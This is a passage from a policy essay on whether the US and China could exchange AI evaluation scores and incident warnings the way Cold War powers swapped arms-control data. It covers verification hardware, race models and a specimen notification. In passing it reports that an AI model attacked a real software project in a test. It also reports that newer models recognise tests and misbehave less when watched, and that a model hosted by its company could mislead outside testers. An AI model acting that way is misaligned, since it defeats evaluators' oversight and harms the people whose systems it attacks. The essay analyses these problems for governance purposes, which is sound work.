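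(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 5%

If none arrives, it rises to:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

These figures are invented, but the danger is plausible. Beijing could have inferred nothing from silence without a channel, but once one exists, silence makes an attack look two and a half times as likely. This happens even if the only reason for the silence is that a company's lawyers are still drafting their report.

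EconoTimes cites a similar worry from Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests starting with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. That would be easier to agree on, but without those details, a country receiving an alert might not learn how to stop a model already in its networks.

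### Proposals that borrow from arms control

Researchers had suggested most of these steps before governments took them up. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) reports on a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, where participants took the idea of confidence-building measures from the Cold War and proposed six for AI. The last column of the table compares the six with what Washington and Beijing had announced by early December 2026.

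| Measure | What it involves | US–China equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Direct contact between officials in an emergency | The incident channel |
| Incident sharing | Reports of failures, so that others can learn from them | Perhaps the same channel, if the alerts contain enough detail |
| Model and system cards | Published accounts of a model's uses, limits and tests | None; companies publish their own |
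| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks that help people tell where an image or text came from | None |
| Joint red-teaming and table-top exercises | Experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, or officials rehearse a crisis | None |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | An exchange of the data and tests that developers use to make models safer | The American plan to exchange testing practices |

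The workshop's report says private companies could carry out many of these measures themselves, because they build most of the models. Cold War governments, by contrast, did not need a manufacturer's consent to announce a military exercise.

A table-top exercise would probably be the most useful next step. Officials from both countries could work through an invented incident, such as the grid intrusion above, to find out where they disagree about whether to send an alert and what to put in it, without having to reveal anything about a real model.

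Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, discussed earlier, also considers how states could check compliance with a treaty restricting AI development. It concentrates on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors can look for chips and data centres. Baker recommends developing affordable ways to check what the hardware is doing without exposing a company's secrets. The second recommendation, which follows the path nuclear inspections took, is to build a first, incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps later if governments choose to.

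Such a system would check the equipment and training behind a model rather than its test scores. The 2026 talks included nothing like it, and governments that kept chip export controls off the agenda are unlikely to open their data centres to inspection as a first step.

Miotto (2025) proposes adapting the Vienna Document to military AI. Some of the document's existing rules would need little change. A state that introduces a new type of major weapon already has to show it to the others, and governments could extend this rule to weapons that use AI to choose targets. They could also add autonomous weapons to the annual description of each unit and mention them in the 42 days' notice of a large exercise. If a neighbour's drones behaved strangely near a border, a government could use the procedure for unusual military activity and expect an explanation within 48 hours. That would be far too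 slow for drones already in flight, so the states would still need something like the incident channel.

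## Which conditions hold for AI evaluation results

New START's figures met the four conditions that seem necessary for a lasting exchange. Both sides counted the same unit, that unit changed slowly, each side could check the other's figures, and the figures did not endanger the side that supplied them. AI test scores meet none of these conditions fully. They come closest for released models, because rivals can test those themselves.

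### Whether two scores mean the same thing

A model's score depends partly on how well testers elicit its abilities, and testers keep getting better at this. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which significantly improved performance on many tasks. A score can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

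Two governments could agree on standard prompts, tools and computing budgets for AI evaluations. START I showed that an agreed number can be useful without being accurate, but its counting rule usually overstated the real number, which limited the fear of a hidden surplus. A standard AI test understates what a model can do, since a determined team can usually get more out of it than the standard conditions allow, and planners would still have to guess how much more.

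Tests also become less reliable once their questions appear in a model's training data, because the model's score can then rise without any gain in ability. New questions solve that problem but make it hard to compare this year's score with last year's.

Some models also recognise tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases that it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. Its measured rate is 5.5 per cent if it recognises half of the tests and 1.9 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. The model looks much safer in the second case but would behave just as badly in real use.

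### Whether reports can keep up

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting.

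That is an average gain of about three percentage points a month. If results were exchanged every six months, as data were under New START, a figure could be about 18 points too low by the time the next one arrived. By comparison, Russia's count of deployed warheads took five years to rise by 17 per cent.

Progress also comes in jumps. In Anthropic's table, its earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent, and Fable 5.2 scored roughly double that. Governments could respond by sending a notification for each new model, as the United States and Russia did for each missile. But a missile came under New START when it left the factory. A model has no equivalent moment, because its developers test unfinished versions for months and keep adjusting it after release. A notice at the end of the main training run would give a rival early warning of an unannounced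 product, while a notice on release day would mostly repeat the company's publicity.

Delays matter more as computers get faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop developing stronger AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, so it could begin just after one six-monthly report and catch up before the next. After 18.9 months, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. These figures come from an invented scenario for a pause, which is much more demanding than an exchange of scores, but the problem of a fixed reporting interval applies to both.

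### Whether a rival can check the figures

Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not what the models inside it can do. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), detection is reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The paper also cites a search of public sources by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The search covered only large facilities, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

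Most proposals for checking AI agreements concern computing power. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs or data centres, including energy monitoring, customs records, inspections and chips that report their own location. These methods could show a government whether a rival had enough chips to build a much stronger model, but not how that model would score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state could still hide training by splitting a large run between several small data centres, or by disguising it as the everyday running of a finished model.

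If a model is already on sale, a rival can repeat the test, as American and Chinese laboratories have done with each other's models. This works best when anyone can download the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers might recognise the testers' questions or internet addresses and give misleading answers.

For unreleased models, a government would need much more access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks.

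| What inspectors have to confirm | Possible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company did the training or testing it declared | Repeat part of the work, or record data passing between chips | A company might design its data or code to pass the check |
| The model has the declared properties, such as its test score | Run the test on secure hardware | Current hardware is probably hackable |
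| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Compare their power use with the work declared | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
| There are no hidden data centres | Satellites, chip records, whistleblowers and spies | Small sites are hard to find |

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to confirm a model's score without the company showing anyone the model or the auditors revealing their questions. The company loads its model and the auditors load their test into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer. The computer runs the test, signs the result cryptographically and publishes it in a public registry. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this general kind of confidential testing with Anthropic. They also warn of untrusted suppliers, which would be a serious problem between the United States and China because each country's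 inspectors would hesitate to rely on the other's chips.

Other methods would reduce the need to trust the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove mathematically that it had run a test correctly without revealing the model. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that researchers have done this only for certain kinds of model, and that the time and memory needed vary greatly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data) of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. This could expose undeclared work, but it would not show whether the testers had chosen a suitable test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)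 judges such hardware checks feasible in principle but unevenly developed.

Inspectors also need to do all four tasks reasonably well. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a false score, 80 per cent for a false training record, 70 per cent for undeclared work in a known data centre and 20 per cent for a hidden one. A government that wants to cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the chance of catching it is about 20 per cent, even with better testing hardware.

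A confirmed score also proves only that a particular model can do at least this well, not that its owner has no stronger model or that the testers tried hard. A government that wanted to look weaker could submit last year's model and get a genuine certificate. Worst-case planners worry about a rival's hidden strength, so they need to know the maximum. New START's inspectors came closer to establishing a maximum, because missile identifiers and satellites made it hard to keep a secret stock of spare missiles.

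Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could begin sooner because they need no new technology, although their success would depend on how well a government controlled its people. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting large data centres might cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, if researchers first developed affordable ways to check the chips. Access and secrecy are therefore probably bigger obstacles than paying inspectors.

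### Whether a score gives too much away

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that the companies had restricted access to weaknesses they had found. If a company reported only that its model had broken three of twenty encryption methods, a rival would learn fairly little. Naming the three methods would show the rival where to look, and describing the attacks would spare it most of the work of developing them.

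Even a bare evaluation score has some value to competitors, because it shows them that a line of research is worth pursuing, whereas a count of Russian missiles never helped the Pentagon design missiles. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked test results could point competitors towards research they had not thought promising.

Tests are often more sensitive than their results. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know what good advice would look like. Bucknall and colleagues note that a precise test also gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress. They are less worried about tests of whether a model produces false or biased content. Governments have a separate reason to hide tests of the AI systems they use themselves. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026)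 says states want to conceal the tasks, data and standards used in diplomatic and intelligence work.

A government could share the score and keep the test secret, much as CFE inspectors could count tanks without examining their armour. The inspectors could interpret their count because they knew what a tank was, but a rival that receives a score of 89 on a secret test cannot tell whether the test was difficult. Secure hardware might help here too, if each side supplied part of the test and the computer reported only whether the model had passed.

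### Whether both sides would gain

The best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. China would learn from an exchange of scores how far behind it was. The United States would learn less, since anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models. It would gain most from scores for unreleased Chinese models, but to share those, China would have to trust that the United States was being equally open about its own.

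Some former American officials think even general talks are worthwhile. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu also asked how the United States could understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities if it was shut out. That is a fair argument for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

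The two sides could trade different things. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a leading state shares some of its technical discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A leader may also share safety techniques without asking for anything in return, because a rival's accident could harm it. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. For the same reason, Washington has more to gain from learning that a Chinese model evades its operators' control than from learning how well it writes software.

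### Whether governments control the information

The Soviet leadership could order its generals to count their tanks, but the president of the United States cannot rely on getting a company's private test results so easily. Results for an unreleased model may never leave the company. Thurnherr notes that companies may withhold information from a government institute unless the law requires them to share it, especially if they fear the institute will pass it on.

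Companies also influence what their government will agree to. Wasil and colleagues found that the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies could make the same objection, since a model's design and training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

The American government has some access to companies' models. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. But to exchange evaluation results, governments would need regular access to every important model and permission to share the results with a foreign rival. China's government can probably get such information from its companies more easily, through the security assessments it already requires.

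### Whether anyone could settle a dispute

The United States and China have no equivalent of New START's commission. The AI dialogue they announced in September 2026 could become one, but its members would need the technical knowledge to argue about prompts and computing budgets. They might have to decide, for example, whether a model that succeeded on its tenth attempt had passed, or whether a new version needed a new notification.

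They would also need an agreed way to respond to suspicious results. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, carrying out a focused investigation or closer checks. More drastic steps include temporarily halting a group of AI computers or imposing a partial penalty. Without an agreed procedure, a disagreement over how somebody ran a test could quickly become a public accusation of cheating.

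### A specimen notification

Suppose an American company runs the earlier hacking test, with its 100 practice networks, on an unreleased model, and the US government reports the result to China. The table compares this hypothetical report with what Russia would have reported after loading an RS-24 missile into a silo.

| Field | New START entry | Could the United States check it? | AI evaluation entry | Could China check it? |
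|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Missile loaded into silo on 4 June | Partly, by satellite | Testing finished on 4 June | No |
| Identifier | Missile's own number | Yes, at an inspection | Fingerprint of the model's file | Only with access to the file or on agreed secure hardware |
| Location | Coordinates of the silo | Yes, by satellite | Name of the data centre | The building, but not what ran inside |
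| Test | Not needed | – | Hacking test, version 4 | Yes, if both sides have a copy |
| Effort | Not needed | – | Ten attempts per network, standard tools | Only by watching or repeating the test |
| Result | Four warheads, reported in the next six-monthly update | Yes, at an inspection | 89 of 100 files retrieved | On secure hardware, or roughly after release |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Not needed | – | Found in 6 of 100 runs | Only from full records of the runs |
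| Other holdings | All missiles of this type | Largely, through satellites, identifiers and inspections | No stronger model in testing | No |

When the message arrived, China could fully check only one AI entry, the test version. It could not check the last entry at all, and that entry may matter most to a military planner.

If the company releases the model a few months later, Chinese experts can run the test themselves. That prospect would discourage Washington from sending a wildly false figure. But by then the company will probably have added safeguards that make the model refuse to hack. If the Chinese testers retrieved only 30 files, they could not tell whether the first report was wrong or the safeguards were working. This would be less of a problem if they could download the model, since testers can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

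### Could accurate scores make a race more dangerous?

A score could do harm even if both sides believed it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* always wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by choosing a lower *s*. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

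Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on the size of its lead. It sets its safety level at the lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can afford to be completely safe. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

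| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the safest case is the one where neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. But AI companies test their own models, so the last two columns are more realistic. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close. Disclosure can still help when enmity is low and capability matters relatively little, as in the fourth row.

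The model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes perfect knowledge, a guaranteed winner and no chance of an agreement. They acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The model therefore leaves out trust-building, one of the main reasons governments exchanged military data.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up, with two states, but add luck. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in *c* − *s* and on how decisive the race is, *m*:

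1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 60 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, neglecting safety gains a state very little, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

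The paper illustrates both effects with historical cases. Accurate Soviet figures might have calmed American leaders during the missile gap, but Sputnik revealed a close race in space. President Eisenhower, who had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent, then gave it priority, and the first American satellite flew four months later. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

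Whether scores would calm today's AI rivals therefore depends on how decisive they think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will expect a decisive race when they expect rapid progress. In 2023 they treated talk of imminent human-level AI as hype and cited experts who thought it was decades away. Progress has since been much faster than those experts expected, and AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a small lead could grow quickly. This weakens their case for disclosure. But trailing companies have often matched new models within months, which suggests a small lead may not last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also warns that knowing too much about a rival's progress could lead states to neglect safety, though it argues self-interest could still lead them to pause.

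A trailing state that learned from the leader's high score that it was hopelessly behind might stop racing and concentrate on safer uses of AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when the rivalry is only moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and hostile rival that saw a small gap would be more likely to cut its safety testing, steal the leader's model or train its own to do well on the same test. China and the United States are closer to this second case, so a score that reassured Washington about its lead could alarm Beijing.

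### Ranking what rivals could share

The table shows how far each of the seven conditions holds for the four kinds of information the two governments could exchange. It assumes that they can agree on what counts as an incident and that they report test results for each new model. The judgements are rough, and "partly" covers anything from nearly met to barely met.

| Condition | Test methods | Incident warnings | Safety results | Capability scores |
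|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Changes slowly compared with reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Independent checks | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Harmless to share | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Comparable value | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Government control | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dispute body | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **4 met, 2 partly** | **2 met, 4 partly** | **0 met, 6 partly** | **0 met, 5 partly** |

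Test methods meet the conditions best. Each government can write its own and can check a rival's by trying them on its own models. Incident warnings come second. Each warning concerns a single event, so rapid progress in AI does not make it out of date, and both countries would benefit from hearing about an AI system that had escaped control. But a country can confirm an attack on its own networks much more easily than an accident inside a foreign laboratory. Safety results, such as how often a model deceives its operators, rank slightly above capability scores because each country would suffer from an accident in the other.

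Earlier assessments broadly agree. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols, including standards for reporting incidents, less risky than cooperation on evaluations. Thurnherr proposes sharing incident definitions and general testing standards by default, and deciding case by case on detailed methods and on results for released models. Results for unreleased models would be withheld even from a network of other countries' AI safety institutes. The proposal was for institutes that mostly cooperated already, so the case for caution is stronger between rivals.

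The ranking shows what would be easiest to share, not what would help most. Methods rank high partly because they reveal nothing about any particular model, so an agreed test procedure will not reassure American officials who fear a secret Chinese system. Incident warnings are probably the better place to start, even though they meet fewer conditions, because they could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

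The best argument for sharing capability scores is that governments may otherwise race to match a capability their rival doesn't have. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. American officials who overestimate an unreleased Chinese model might press their own companies to skip safety tests, and an accurate score could prevent that.

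The best argument against an exchange is that a score can't provide this reassurance. Germany would have had to prove that it had no bomb, but a test score shows only what one model can do. An official who suspected that the other side had a stronger model in a hidden data centre would have no reason to relax. If the official believed the score and it showed a close race, the pressure to cut corners could increase. For unreleased models, this argument is stronger than the case for an exchange until inspectors can look for undeclared computing as well as confirm scores. For released models, an exchange would do little harm, but each side can find out most of the same information for itself.

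Instead of sharing scores, governments could agree to notify each other when any model reached a dangerous level of ability, such as breaking into 50 of the 100 practice networks. Small differences in testing would matter less, except for models near that level, and secure hardware could confirm the result without revealing the exact score. But the government that received the first notification would learn that it was behind, and if both governments thought the race was decisive, it might respond by rushing to get its own model to the same level.
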